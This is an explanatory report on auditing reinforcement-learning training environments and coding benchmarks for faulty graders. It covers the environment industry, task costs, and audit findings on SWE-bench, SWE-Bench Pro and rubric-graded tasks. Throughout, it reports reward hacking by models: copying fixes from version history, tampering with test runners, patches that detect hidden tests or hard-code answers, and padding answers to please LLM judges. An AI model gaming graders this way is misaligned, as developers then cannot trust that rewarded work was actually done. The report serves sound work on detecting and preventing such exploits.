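# Auditing reinforcement learning environments for exploitable graders and broken tasks

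## What is a training environment, and who builds them?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by having it attempt tasks, scoring each attempt, and shifting the model towards whatever scored well. The companies that make large language models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have relied on it heavily since OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that learned to reason by working through mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Earlier stages of training use text that already exists on the internet, but developers have to build most reinforcement learning tasks from scratch, as Kourabi and Patel (2026) point out in *RL Environments and RL for Science*. Training environments are the software in which models practise these tasks, and an industry has grown up to make and sell them.

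Scoring has to be automatic because no team of people could mark every attempt. But a scoring program can reward work that does not complete the task, or reject work that does, and the model learns from the score in either case. Auditing an environment means looking for such faults and fixing them, ideally before training begins.

### A bug in a repository

Suppose an open-source date library has a function that adds a year to a date, and it crashes on 29 February. A user reports the bug. A developer fixes the function and adds two tests that would catch the bug if it returned. Someone who builds training material can turn this episode into an exercise for a model.

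The builder takes the repository from just before the fix and packages it in a container, along with an operating system and the software it needs. A container is a self-contained copy of a machine that a lab can start afresh thousands of times. The *environment* is the container plus the actions the model can take inside it (reading files, editing them, running commands).

A *task* is an instruction to carry out in that environment plus a way to score the result. Here the instruction is the user's bug report, perhaps reworded. The *grader*, which many papers call a verifier, is a program that runs the developer's two new tests, which the model has not seen, and the older tests that passed before and should still pass. It returns a reward of 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise. The developer's fix becomes the *reference solution*, also called the "gold patch" or "oracle". Builders use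 it to check the task by confirming that the new tests fail on the original repository and pass once the fix is applied.

Some work, such as a slide deck or a legal memo, can't be checked by running tests. Instead, a second language model often grades it against a rubric, a written list of criteria, and that model also makes errors.

The *policy* is the model in training, seen as a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far. Given the date bug, it might list the files, open the relevant module, change a line, run the visible tests and stop. A *trajectory*, or rollout, is the full record of that attempt, including every action and everything the environment returned.

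Some people call a single container with a single task an environment, while others use the word for a whole collection. Barber and Denain found this when they gathered the views of 18 people at environment start-ups and AI labs for an article published by the research group Epoch AI in early 2026. It is useful to distinguish environments from tasks because the number of tasks per environment varies so much. A coding environment often holds just one task, while a copy of a spreadsheet program may support hundreds, so a single defect in the copy can break all of them.

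### From scores to a changed model

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Kourabi, 2025) describes the training loop using group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The model attempts the same task many times, from a handful to several hundred. The attempts differ because the model's choices are partly random. The grader scores each attempt. The training program then averages the group's scores and adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. The process then repeats with other tasks.

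If 16 of 64 attempts at the date bug pass, the average score is 0.25. Each passing attempt is 0.75 above the average and each failing attempt is 0.25 below it, and these differences set the direction of the adjustment. (The standard version also divides by the spread of scores within the group, which changes the size of the adjustment but not its direction.) If all 64 attempts pass, or all 64 fail, every difference is zero and the model does not change. The model therefore learns nothing from a task it always or never passes, though the lab has still paid for the 64 attempts.

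The largest labs probably use variants of an older algorithm, PPO, in which a second model's prediction of the reward replaces the group average. A score that matches this prediction doesn't change the model being trained either.

Labs therefore want tasks of middling difficulty for the model they are training. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees asked for a minimum pass rate of 2 to 3 percent, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Even at a true pass rate of 2 percent, a group of 64 attempts will contain no success about 27 percent of the time. At the other end, a lab might discard a task once the model passes it around 70 percent of the time. When a task has no successes, nobody can tell from the score alone whether it is hard or impossible. One founder would trust such a task only if a second person, working blind, had solved it.

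This calculation does not depend on how an attempt passed. Suppose 4 of the 16 successful attempts copied the developer's fix from the repository's version history, which the builder forgot to remove, instead of diagnosing the bug. Copying the fix is an exploit, a way to earn the reward without doing the task, yet these 4 attempts get the same 0.75 as the other 12. Interviewees warned of this exploit, and resistance to exploits was the quality they most consistently wanted in an environment.

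### The builders

Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 specialist start-ups in January 2026, most with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Some hire overseas developers to copy the interface of a site such as DoorDash, so that a model can practise ordering food without using the real site. Others rebuild workplace software like Slack or Salesforce, and Mechanize concentrates on software engineering. Most sell under exclusive contracts and keep their products closed, though Prime Intellect runs an open hub. Investors have kept funding newcomers since. *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) reported one round in July, and *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported another in October.

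The data contractors are much bigger. Firms such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing made their names by supplying people to write and label training data, and they now sell environments as well. A lab that needs several hundred accounting tasks can get accountants from them faster than it could hire its own, and the accountants write the instructions, expected solutions and rubrics. Such experts are expensive. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters advertising that rate for attorneys.

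In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, one of the specialist start-ups, in a deal that shows how the work is divided. Mercor's network of more than 5 million experts writes the tasks and the graders, while Deeptune builds the software in which the tasks run (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). A fault can arise in either part or from a mismatch between them, such as when an accountant's rubric assumes that a simulated ledger behaves like a real one and it doesn't.

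Labs also build environments themselves. This avoids the vendor's markup and keeps training priorities secret, and in a field like AI research the lab's own staff are the experts. One founder told Barber and Denain that there had recently been "substantially more in-housing", and OpenAI has been building its own human data team. Software companies such as Salesforce and Slack are another source, since they know their products' quirks better than anyone imitating them, but the terms of their partnerships with labs are mostly private.

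Language models also help build environments. Automated pipelines can turn the public history of GitHub, the main host for open-source code, into tasks much like the date bug, with a language model working out how to install each repository. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub. Kourabi and Patel expect that the leading American labs run similar pipelines on private code, but they infer this from public methods, and the labs haven't described doing it.

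According to the same account, labs buy environments in different ways. Anthropic works with more than a dozen vendors, is often a young company's first customer, and requires most of its vendors to build on specified software frameworks. OpenAI buys from fewer vendors and spends more. At Google DeepMind, individual research teams buy their own environments. One lab may well accept an environment with a flaw that another lab's intake checks would catch.

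### What a task costs

Most tasks sell for $200 to $2,000, according to several of Barber and Denain's interviewees. A very complex software engineering task might sell for $20,000, but this is rare. The software around the tasks is priced separately, at about $20,000 for a copy of an ordinary website and, by one interviewee's account, around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product like Slack. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. A $400,000 contract spent entirely on tasks at typical prices would buy between 200 and 2,000 of them.

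Exclusive use of a task costs four to five times as much as shared use. Exclusivity also affects quality, because only one customer might notice that the task is broken. Sharing a task gives more customers a chance to notice, but its flaws then affect several labs' models.

Whether $200 is a sensible price for a task depends on how much the lab spends running it. The best-known estimate comes from Mechanize, which sells environments and so benefits if buyers think good ones are worth a lot. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) assume that one attempt takes 500,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. At $15 per million tokens, the list price at the time for output from xAI's Grok 4, an attempt costs $7.50. A group of 64 attempts costs $480, and a lab that reuses the task in five training runs spends $2,400. Erdil et al. argue that data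 and compute are complements, so a lab that economises on the task wastes the much larger sum it spends on compute.

The $2,400 was a forecast, made in August 2025 for about a year later, though Barber and Denain cite it as if it described current spending. In August 2025, Mechanize was seeing attempts of 100,000 tokens. The same multiplication gives $480 for attempts of that length, so Erdil and colleagues thought it inefficient then to pay much less than $500 for a task.

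The estimate is the product of four numbers, so an error in any of them changes the total by the same proportion. The token price seems the least reliable, because a customer's price equals the lab's cost only if the lab could have sold the same computing time to someone else. At a tenth of that price, the total falls to $240, and a $200 task no longer looks like a false economy. The market also hadn't moved as far as Mechanize predicted when Epoch AI conducted its interviews; "a few thousand dollars" was still above the usual range. Still, the direction of the argument seems right. A broken task costs its purchase price plus a roughly similar sum in wasted computation, not counting the effect of anything the model may have learned from it.

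Total spending is less certain. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* gives a much lower figure of tens of millions of dollars a year, likely to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even at the high end, that is less than $500 million. Wing VC is an investor in Bespoke Labs, so it has more reason to overstate the market than to understate it. But its estimate covers only vendors of coding and computer-use environments, so the two figures may not cover the same spending. ForkLog gives a second-hand figure for OpenAI of about $1 billion in 2025, rising to $8 billion by 2030, which includes both environments and human experts. At the usual prices, $1 billion spent on tasks alone would buy between 500,000 and 5 million of them.

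The firmest figures from 2026 come from one seller, Mercor. It took in $614 million in the first half of the year, about 91 percent of it from companies that build foundation models, according to a financial document that The Information obtained and 茄子 (2026) described in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Roughly two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes straight to its contractors. *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (Lazarus, 2026) reported that the company was earning at an annual rate of $2 billion by June. In November, its chief executive announced a further $750 million from investors, partly to build more environments, in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026). These sums cover all of Mercor's data work, and the share for environments is unknown.

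Computing still costs far more than environments, and projections put OpenAI's research computing at about $19 billion for 2026. But a lab cannot fix a shortage of good environments just by spending more if quality control is scarce, and Barber and Denain's interviewees described quality control as the difficulty.

### Why benchmarks come into it

Most of the environments that leading labs train on are private, so outsiders can rarely audit them, but they can audit benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks researchers use to measure models. Coding benchmarks have the same format as coding environments used for training. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of bugs from real Python projects, supplies a repository at a particular commit, a description of the problem and a set of hidden tests, as in the date example. Vendors sell the same product for both purposes, though one start-up employee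 estimated that requests for training outnumber requests for benchmarking by 10 or 20 to 1. When an auditor finds hidden tests in a benchmark that reject correct fixes, there is good reason to expect the same fault in training tasks made by the same method.

Benchmarks are a better guide to the kinds of fault than to how often they occur. Private tasks don't get the public scrutiny that famous benchmarks do, which suggests that more of them are faulty. But a lab that has run a task hundreds of times has evidence about its grader that few benchmark maintainers have. Labs also select tasks of middling difficulty, which changes the mix of faults. A lab that drops every task the model never passes will drop those whose tests reject all correct work, along with those that are merely hard. It will keep a task that the model passes 5 percent of the time through an exploit, because the task looks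 ideal by pass rate alone.

The comparison weakens further outside coding. Demand is growing for environments that cover office work, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records, and long tasks that run across several applications. Findings about unit tests don't apply well to rubrics that a language model grades against. The stakes also differ, because a bad grader in a benchmark misstates a score, while one used in training repeatedly shifts the model's weights towards whatever earned the reward.

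## What can be wrong with a task or its grader?

A task is sound if every solution that satisfies its instruction passes and every other solution fails. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) used this definition to repair SWE-Bench Pro, a public benchmark of 731 coding tasks from real software projects. A grader can err by accepting incorrect solutions or rejecting correct ones. The table shows both errors for the leap-day bug described earlier, where a function crashes when it adds a year to 29 February.

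| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Work does what the instruction asked | Correct accept: the function returns 28 February and the tests pass | False reject: the function returns 1 March, which the bug report allows, but a test expects 28 February |
| Work does not do what the instruction asked | False accept: the function no longer crashes but returns the wrong year, and no test checks the year | Correct reject: the function still crashes and a test fails |

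Much of the literature calls a false accept a false positive and a false reject a false negative. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, defines the false positive rate as the share of incorrect attempts that earn a reward, and the false negative rate as the share of correct attempts that don't. Most attempts at a hard task are incorrect, so even a low false positive rate can mean that many of the rewarded attempts are incorrect. Suppose a model solves a task in 100 of 1,000 attempts, and the grader wrongly accepts 5 percent of the 900 failures and wrongly rejects 10 percent of the 100 successes. The grader then rewards 135 attempts, and 45 of them, a third, are incorrect.

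Auditors often classify defects by the part that needs repair, but they can disagree about which part that is. If a test requires something the instruction never mentions, one auditor may call the test too strict and another may call the instruction incomplete. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a July 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the categories assigned by engineers overlapped with those assigned by an automated pipeline in 74 percent of cases. Sorting defects by their effect on the grade is easier, because a test with unstated requirements fails correct work under either label.

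### Wrong work that passes

The simplest cause of a false accept is a set of tests that leaves part of the work unchecked. One SWE-Bench Pro task requires adding a cache to a program called flipt, to store results so that the program can fetch them again quickly. The hidden tests cover only error cases, so a cache passes even if its write function does nothing and its read function always reports that it found nothing. Dan and colleagues discarded the task because their engineers did not write new tests.

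Tests can also run many cases and still check very little if most of the cases have the same expected answer. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training teams of AI agents in 147 environments, describes a task to build an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. An interpreter that reported an error for every input earned 75 percent of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 attempts ended at exactly that score.

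Some graders check a proxy for the work, not the work itself. *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, by Auriel W, gives the example of a customer support environment that gives reward when a ticket's status changes to "resolved". The model can earn that reward by changing the status without solving the customer's problem. The post draws on years of reading training trajectories, including at Google's Gemini team.

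A grader can also pass a model that does everything the instruction asked and then something extra. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, examined two benchmarks of office and everyday software that researchers also use for training. One AppWorld task asks the model to request money from each coworker who hasn't paid for a dinner. The reference solution sends three requests. Abrich sent one of them twice, and the run still passed because the tests match requests to coworkers by name without counting them. When called once after submission, WorkArena's form grader passed all 36 runs in which Abrich filled in a field the task hadn't mentioned. These counts don't estimate how often real models make such mistakes, since Abrich designed the extra actions after reading the graders' code.

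Better tests do not help when the model can look up the answer, because a copied fix is correct code and would pass any fair test. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in 2025 that what matters for an evaluation is whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood about the rules.

Answers can also be in places other than the version history, where the model found the fix in the date example. According to *Maco-RL* (2026), which describes training on a mix of agent tasks, models also recovered working code from leftover build files and second copies of the source, both in training and on benchmarks. In the training environments behind *Avalon-M1*, the most common leak was in the feedback shown to the model, where error messages and test results contained reference answers or the names of hidden tests. A model with open network access can download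 the fix from the project's public page. Some SWE-Bench Pro instructions described the reference solution file by file.

A model may also remember the answer from an earlier stage of training, which removing files from the container can't prevent. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), every frontier model tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for at least some of the benchmark's tasks.

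Finally, the model may be able to tamper with the grader. SWE-Bench Pro originally ran its tests in the same container where the model had worked. The grader first restored the test files, but not the other software that the tests relied on. Dan and colleagues showed that a scripted agent could get full marks without editing any source code, by replacing the program that ran the tests. Some models, unable to download a component they needed, forged one in a part of the container that the grader relied on. Their patches passed in that container but failed in a fresh one.

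### Right work that fails

Another SWE-Bench Pro task asks the model to make vuls, a security scanner, list the applications installed on a Mac. If the scanner can't read an application's name, then according to the instruction, it should use the name of the application's directory. In the hidden test, that directory is called "Sample.app". Two of the agent set-ups that Dan and colleagues ran followed the instruction and reported "Sample.app". The test accepted only "Sample", because the developer's fix strips the ".app" suffix, a step the instruction didn't mention. No set-up had solved the task before the engineers added the suffix rule to the instruction. Afterwards, all five systems they tried solved it.

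Building tasks from the history of open-source projects naturally produces this kind of mismatch. As OpenAI points out, developers write tests to check a particular change, which they have usually discussed at length with people who know the project. They have no reason to allow for an outsider who solves the problem differently. In a SWE-bench Verified task taken from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a new function by a name that appears nowhere in the problem description. Any solution that uses another name fails before the tests can check its behavior.

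Tests can also cover more work than the instruction describes. One task is based on a change to the mathematics library sympy that fixed three bugs, but the task's description covers only one. OpenAI found that models often fixed that bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two. In other cases, the instruction and the tests contradict each other. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, the instruction specifies one type of object as a function's input, but the test passes a different type.

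Format is a common problem when a program compares a short answer with a reference. A checker that compares text may reject "0.5" when the reference is "1/2". Gupta and Joshi conclude from the studies they reviewed that these checkers mostly err by rejecting correct work, while software tests mostly err by accepting incorrect work.

The reference answer can also be wrong. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) gives examples from TMax, a collection of training tasks for command-line work. Some TMax tasks had incorrect reference answers or inconsistent tests, so good solutions earned no reward. Others rewarded bad solutions because answers were leaked or checks were missing.

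Time and memory limits can cause a false reject even when the instruction and tests agree. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, contributors set the limits based on their own experience running the tasks. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, found that some limits were so tight that the reference solution or the grader hit them. They raised these limits to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and grader needed.

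The grader can use up the memory by itself. For several SWE-Bench Pro projects, it ran the whole repository's tests when only a few counted towards the grade, so some runs timed out or ran out of memory. In others, the test software started up to 128 parallel processes to run a small file and crashed without running any tests.

### Why a fix for one error can cause the other

For the leap-day function, a test that checks only for crashes will accept code that returns the wrong year. Requiring the exact date that the developer's version returns, 28 February, catches that error but also rejects code that returns 1 March. The builder could accept only those two dates, but would first have to realise that both are reasonable, and most tasks allow far more variation than this one.

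Automated repair can also make a grader reject correct solutions. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a language model wrote extra tests to stop known-incorrect patches from passing. The tests were defective 61.9 percent of the time, rejecting the reference solution. Some anti-cheating checks added during the *Avalon-M1* training run also blocked honest work.

Loosening a grader can make it accept wrong answers. One mathematics checker in Gupta and Joshi's review accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or larger. It probably allowed a small relative error, which is sensible for measurements but wrong for counts.

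Changing the instruction instead of the test avoids this trade-off, but it can reveal part of the solution. Dan and colleagues added missing requirements to instructions and never changed a test to match an instruction. If a test depended on how the developer happened to write the code, they discarded the task, because stating the requirement would have revealed the answer. Buchanan and colleagues more often relaxed the test, to keep the task as hard as its author intended.

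A stricter test doesn't have to reject more valid work if it checks something the instruction already implies. In the AppWorld dinner task, each coworker should clearly receive one request. Abrich added a check on the number of new records to this task and to a similar one about a song queue. The new checks rejected all six runs with duplicates and passed all six correct runs. They also passed all 13 earlier runs by AI agents that the original tests had accepted. However, the sample is small, and 12 of those 13 runs made the same changes as the reference solution, so the results are only weak evidence of how the checks would handle unusual but valid approaches.

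### Grades that depend on something else

Other defects make the grade depend on things mostly unrelated to the quality of the work. Auriel W describes a training environment where a model acts as a sales agent with an imitation customer database. When many attempts run at once, a caching bug makes the database return records that are several minutes old. The model makes a reasonable decision based on an old record and gets a low score. Under a lighter load, the same decision might have earned full marks. According to Auriel W, the model learns to avoid the correct workflow and send marketing emails instead.

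An incomplete reset can also give the model credit or blame for something it didn't do. Each attempt should start from the same state, but sometimes a file or database entry remains from the last attempt. Some environments return a default value when a request takes too long, so an error looks like a success to the model. When several agents work in one environment, they can overwrite each other's files.

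A task can also break after its release without anyone editing it. Terminal-Bench tasks that relied on software packages, public web services or websites stopped working properly when these changed. This often causes false rejects, because even the reference solution no longer runs. But Buchanan and colleagues also found a task, overfull-hbox, in which a broken installation left the grader with nothing to compare the output against, so it accepted work it should have rejected. After the repair, the average pass rate fell from 53.3 to 36.7 percent.

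Some of these errors are systematic, so they don't average out. If the environment crashes and reports a score of zero, the training program treats that zero as a real result. *Avalon-M1* warns that such zeros correlate with what the model was doing. For instance, attempts that run more tests might be more likely to run out of memory, and the model would then get lower scores for being careful.

### When the grader is a language model

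For work that software tests can't assess, the grader is often an LLM judge with a rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which each criterion has a weight and the judge decides whether the answer meets it. When all the weights are positive, the reward is the combined weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. If a rubric has criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points and the judge marks only the first two as met, the reward is 0.8. The reward can be wrong because the judge misapplies the rubric or because the rubric leaves out something important.

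Mahmoud and colleagues measured the judges' mistakes on medical and science questions by comparing five candidate judges with the majority vote of three stronger models. All five wrongly gave credit more often than they wrongly refused it. On science questions, GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit in 19.8 percent of its decisions and wrongly refused it in 4.4 percent. For GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger candidate, the figures were 5.5 and 2.4 percent. These are shares of all decisions, so they can't be compared with the rates that Gupta and Joshi define. The three reference models can be wrong too, though they agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other.

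The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. Judges gave credit for a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them, such as naming a drug but not its dose. They credited claims that the answer implied but never made. They also accepted material on the right topic that didn't make the required point. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions, which suggests that a better judge makes the same kinds of mistakes less often.

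Judges also respond to features that have nothing to do with the rubric. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, treat a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. A model in training can raise its score by increasing only the bias. For their experiments, they deliberately gave the judge a preference for certain words, a warm tone, a particular layout or answers that praise themselves. Earlier work had found such preferences in judges.

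In extreme cases, a judge accepts an answer with almost no content. One study in Gupta and Joshi's review tested judges that compare an answer with a reference. The test answers were just a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. Llama-3-70B accepted them 80.6 percent of the time on average, and OpenAI's o1 accepted them 6 percent of the time. Both models are old now, but even then, being large did not reliably protect a model from this error. Using several judges helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Another study in the review found that nine frontier judges were equivalent to about two independent votes.

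Graders can also fail in more mundane ways. The judges in the *Avalon-M1* environments sometimes timed out, received more text than they could handle, or replied without giving a verdict.

An incomplete rubric is harder to deal with, because the judge can apply it perfectly and still reward a bad answer. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, 90.2 percent of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 8.6 percent was for making true claims or leaving out unwanted material. Listing every way a medical answer could mislead is much harder than listing what it should mention. A model can therefore gain points by adding material, even if some of it is false or irrelevant.

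In one experiment, a model was trained on medical questions with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, and three stronger models then compared its answers with those of the original model. The stronger models preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of questions when they were given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when they were not. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and much wordier.

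*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly leaving out some of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so that the model can't tailor its answers to a fixed list. This improved scores from a stronger judge on other benchmarks by up to 7 percent, but it doesn't add criteria that the rubric is missing.

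## How common are flaws in the tasks that have been checked?

OpenAI judged about 30 percent of the tasks in one leading coding benchmark to be broken, and its figures imply that at least 16 percent are broken in another. One researcher checked rewarded solutions in three public sets of training data and found that between 2 and 7 percent were wrong. These figures measure different things, since some are shares of tasks and others are shares of the attempts that passed or failed. Several auditors also looked only at tasks that a strong model had failed, where unfair graders are likely to be more common.

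### Coding tests that reject correct work

OpenAI ran the first large screening in 2024. It suspected that many tasks in SWE-bench, a benchmark of bugs from 12 open-source Python projects, were hard or impossible for reasons unrelated to programming skill. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of the tasks. Three of them independently rated each task from 0 to 3 for how vague the description was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale or reported another major problem. By this rule, 38.3 percent of the tasks had descriptions that were too vague and 61.1 percent had potentially unfair tests. In total, OpenAI discarded 68.3 percent.

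One unfair test came from scikit-learn, a machine learning library. A user had reported that a function ignored one of its options. The test required the function to issue a warning in the exact words the developers had chosen in a discussion the model couldn't see.

The 68.3 percent figure is probably too high, as OpenAI acknowledged, because one harsh reviewer was enough to remove a task. If each of the three reviewers wrongly flagged 10 percent of sound tasks, independently of the others, they would remove 27 percent of them. But many of the discarded tasks must have been broken. GPT-4o solved 16 percent of the original benchmark and 33.2 percent of the 500 tasks that OpenAI kept as SWE-bench Verified, and scores rose even among tasks of similar difficulty.

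The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of coding ability, rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in the six months to early 2026. To find out whether flawed tasks explained the remaining failures, OpenAI selected 138 tasks that had passed the screening in 2024 but that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. At least 59.4 percent of the tasks were so flawed that even a very capable programmer would struggle to pass them. In 35.5 percent, the tests required implementation details that the description left open, and in 18.8 percent they checked features that the description didn't mention. Another 5.1 percent had other faults.

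OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, choosing ones that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4 percent flaw rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks it found are 16.4 percent of the 500, which is a minimum because the other 362 weren't audited.

A few successes don't prove that a task's tests are fair, because models sometimes pass unfair tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One hidden test needed a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description didn't ask for. The model's reasoning included the fact that the Django web framework had added this parameter in version 4.1.

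OpenAI published an audit of SWE-Bench Pro less than five months after advising developers to switch to it. The best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI first ran an automated filter on the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, which flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. These tasks then went through two separate reviews.

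In one review, AI agents investigated each task several times inside its repository, where they could run the tests and study how earlier attempts had failed. A researcher then read their summaries and judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. In the other review, five experienced engineers examined each task. They formed an opinion from the description, the tests and the reference solution before they saw the filter's analysis, and they passed disagreements on for further investigation. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30 percent and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

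This estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. Nobody in the audit examined the 445 unflagged tasks as closely as the flagged ones. Dan and colleagues also later repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks, though a task can need repair without being broken. However, the engineers saw only tasks that the filter had flagged, which may have inclined them to find fault. The share is not unusual, since Buchanan and colleagues found issues in about 30 percent of Terminal-Bench 2.0.

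The two reviews disagreed most about tests that check too little. For 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, this was the label the engineers chose most often, compared with 4.1 percent in the agent review. Such faults are easy to overlook because reading failed attempts reveals tests that reject good code but not tests that are missing.

### Coding tests that accept wrong work

A more direct way to find weak tests is to try to pass them with incorrect code. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to pass 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified without fixing the bugs. The model saw each task's bug report, hidden tests and the first 30 lines of the reference solution, but it was not allowed to submit that solution. It could propose up to three patches (sets of code changes) per task.

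Sonnet 4 passed the tests on 14 tasks, but on three of them it only resubmitted the reference fix. For the rest, another model wrote a short program that ran the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and compared the results with the reference solution's. On 11 tasks, or 22.4 percent, at least one passing patch behaved differently. Rajan counts these tasks as hackable.

Some of the patches are blatant. For a Django bug involving a type of binary data called a memoryview, the attacker's patch returned the literal text "memoryview" whatever the data contained. Another patch checked which function had called it and applied the fix only if the caller was one of the hidden tests.

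Rajan then repeated the attack with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. It hacked 28, 29 and 28 of the same 49 tasks in three runs, an average of 57.8 percent, and 35 different tasks overall. The tests hadn't changed, so the 22.4 and 57.8 percent figures depend on the attacker, the information it had and the number of tries it got, as well as on the tests.

Sonnet 5.5's average fell sharply, to 32.0 percent, when Rajan withheld the excerpt from the reference solution. This setup is closer to training, where a model doesn't see the reference solution, but the attacker still saw the hidden tests, which a model in training usually can't. However, a model in training may make thousands of attempts and learn from every success, so it could eventually find exploits that an attacker with three tries would miss.

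Without the excerpt, the attacker also couldn't tell which fix to avoid, and 28 of its 91 passing patches were the reference fix. It may have memorized these fixes in earlier training, or the proper fix may have been the shortest way to pass. An auditor who counts every patch from a model told to cheat as an exploit will therefore include correct work. Rajan made this mistake in the first version and reported 28.6 percent instead of 22.4 percent.

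### When a different answer is a wrong answer

A patch can behave differently from the reference patch and still be correct, because bug reports leave many choices open. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which reviewers could confirm only 28.6 percent of such patches as incorrect and couldn't tell whether most of the others were correct.

For example, one of Sonnet 4's patches was hard to classify. The bug report said that a function for comparing version numbers crashed on "1.14dev". The patch fixed that case, but the function still crashed on "1.14rc1", which the reference solution handles. A reviewer could call the patch a complete answer to the report or a lazy one, and Rajan labelled it borderline.

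Stricter definitions give lower rates. If we count only the patches that a reader labelled as real hacks, Sonnet 4 hacked 16.3 percent of the tasks. If the difference has to appear on an input that the bug report describes, the rate is 8.2 percent for Sonnet 4 and 21.8 percent for Sonnet 5.5. All these rates come from the first 50 tasks in the dataset, excluding one whose reference solution failed. These tasks cover only two of the dataset's 12 projects, Django and the astronomy library astropy, so the rates for the whole benchmark could be noticeably higher or lower.

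Models also tend to pass hackable tasks more often than other tasks. In its first run, Sonnet 5.5 got a patch past the tests on 32 tasks, 28 of which were hackable. Across 134 public submissions to the benchmark, models passed these 28 tasks 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of that gap is because some of the other tasks are nearly impossible to pass by any means. Selecting training tasks by pass rate could therefore raise the share that are hackable.

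### Wrong fixes in public training data

Auditors can attack a grader to find out what it would accept, or they can examine training data to see what graders have already accepted. Rajan examined 5,016 trajectories from SWE-smith, a collection of coding tasks whose builders inserted bugs into working software. The developers of SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open model, had trained it to imitate these trajectories. They didn't use reinforcement learning, but they kept only trajectories that passed the tests, so what the model learned still depended on the tests.

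Rajan ran 873 of the rewarded patches and compared their behavior with that of the reference fixes, after excluding patches with the same text as the reference. Of the 873, 60.7 percent behaved differently from the reference on at least one input, and 19.4 percent (169 patches) differed on a case that the task's description mentions. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed those 169 against the description and the test results. It judged 60 to be wrong (6.9 percent of the 873), 91 to be harmlessly different, for example in formatting or the order of results, and 18 to be unclear.

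One of the wrong patches recognised the random numbers the test would generate and looked up the answers in a prepared table. Another removed security checks from a login service. In 15 of the harmless cases, the rewarded patch followed the description more closely than the reference fix did, which points to a different fault.

The 6.9 percent depends on a model's judgement, since no person labelled these patches. A second model, which hadn't seen the first model's verdicts, agreed that 56 of the 60 patches were wrong and called another 32 wrong. The rate is 6.4 percent counting only patches that both models called wrong, and 10.5 percent counting those that either did. Rajan later reviewed the remaining trajectories and found 324 wrong fixes in total, about 6.5 percent of the whole collection.

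R2E-Gym, another public training collection, gave a similar result. Of 485 rewarded patches, 16.7 percent differed from the reference on a case in the description, and the reviewing model judged 5.4 percent wrong. One patch it judged wrong set a cookie for every subdomain of a website when the user had asked for the opposite. R2E-Gym's reference fixes are changes made to real projects, which usually allow more valid alternatives than undoing an inserted bug does.

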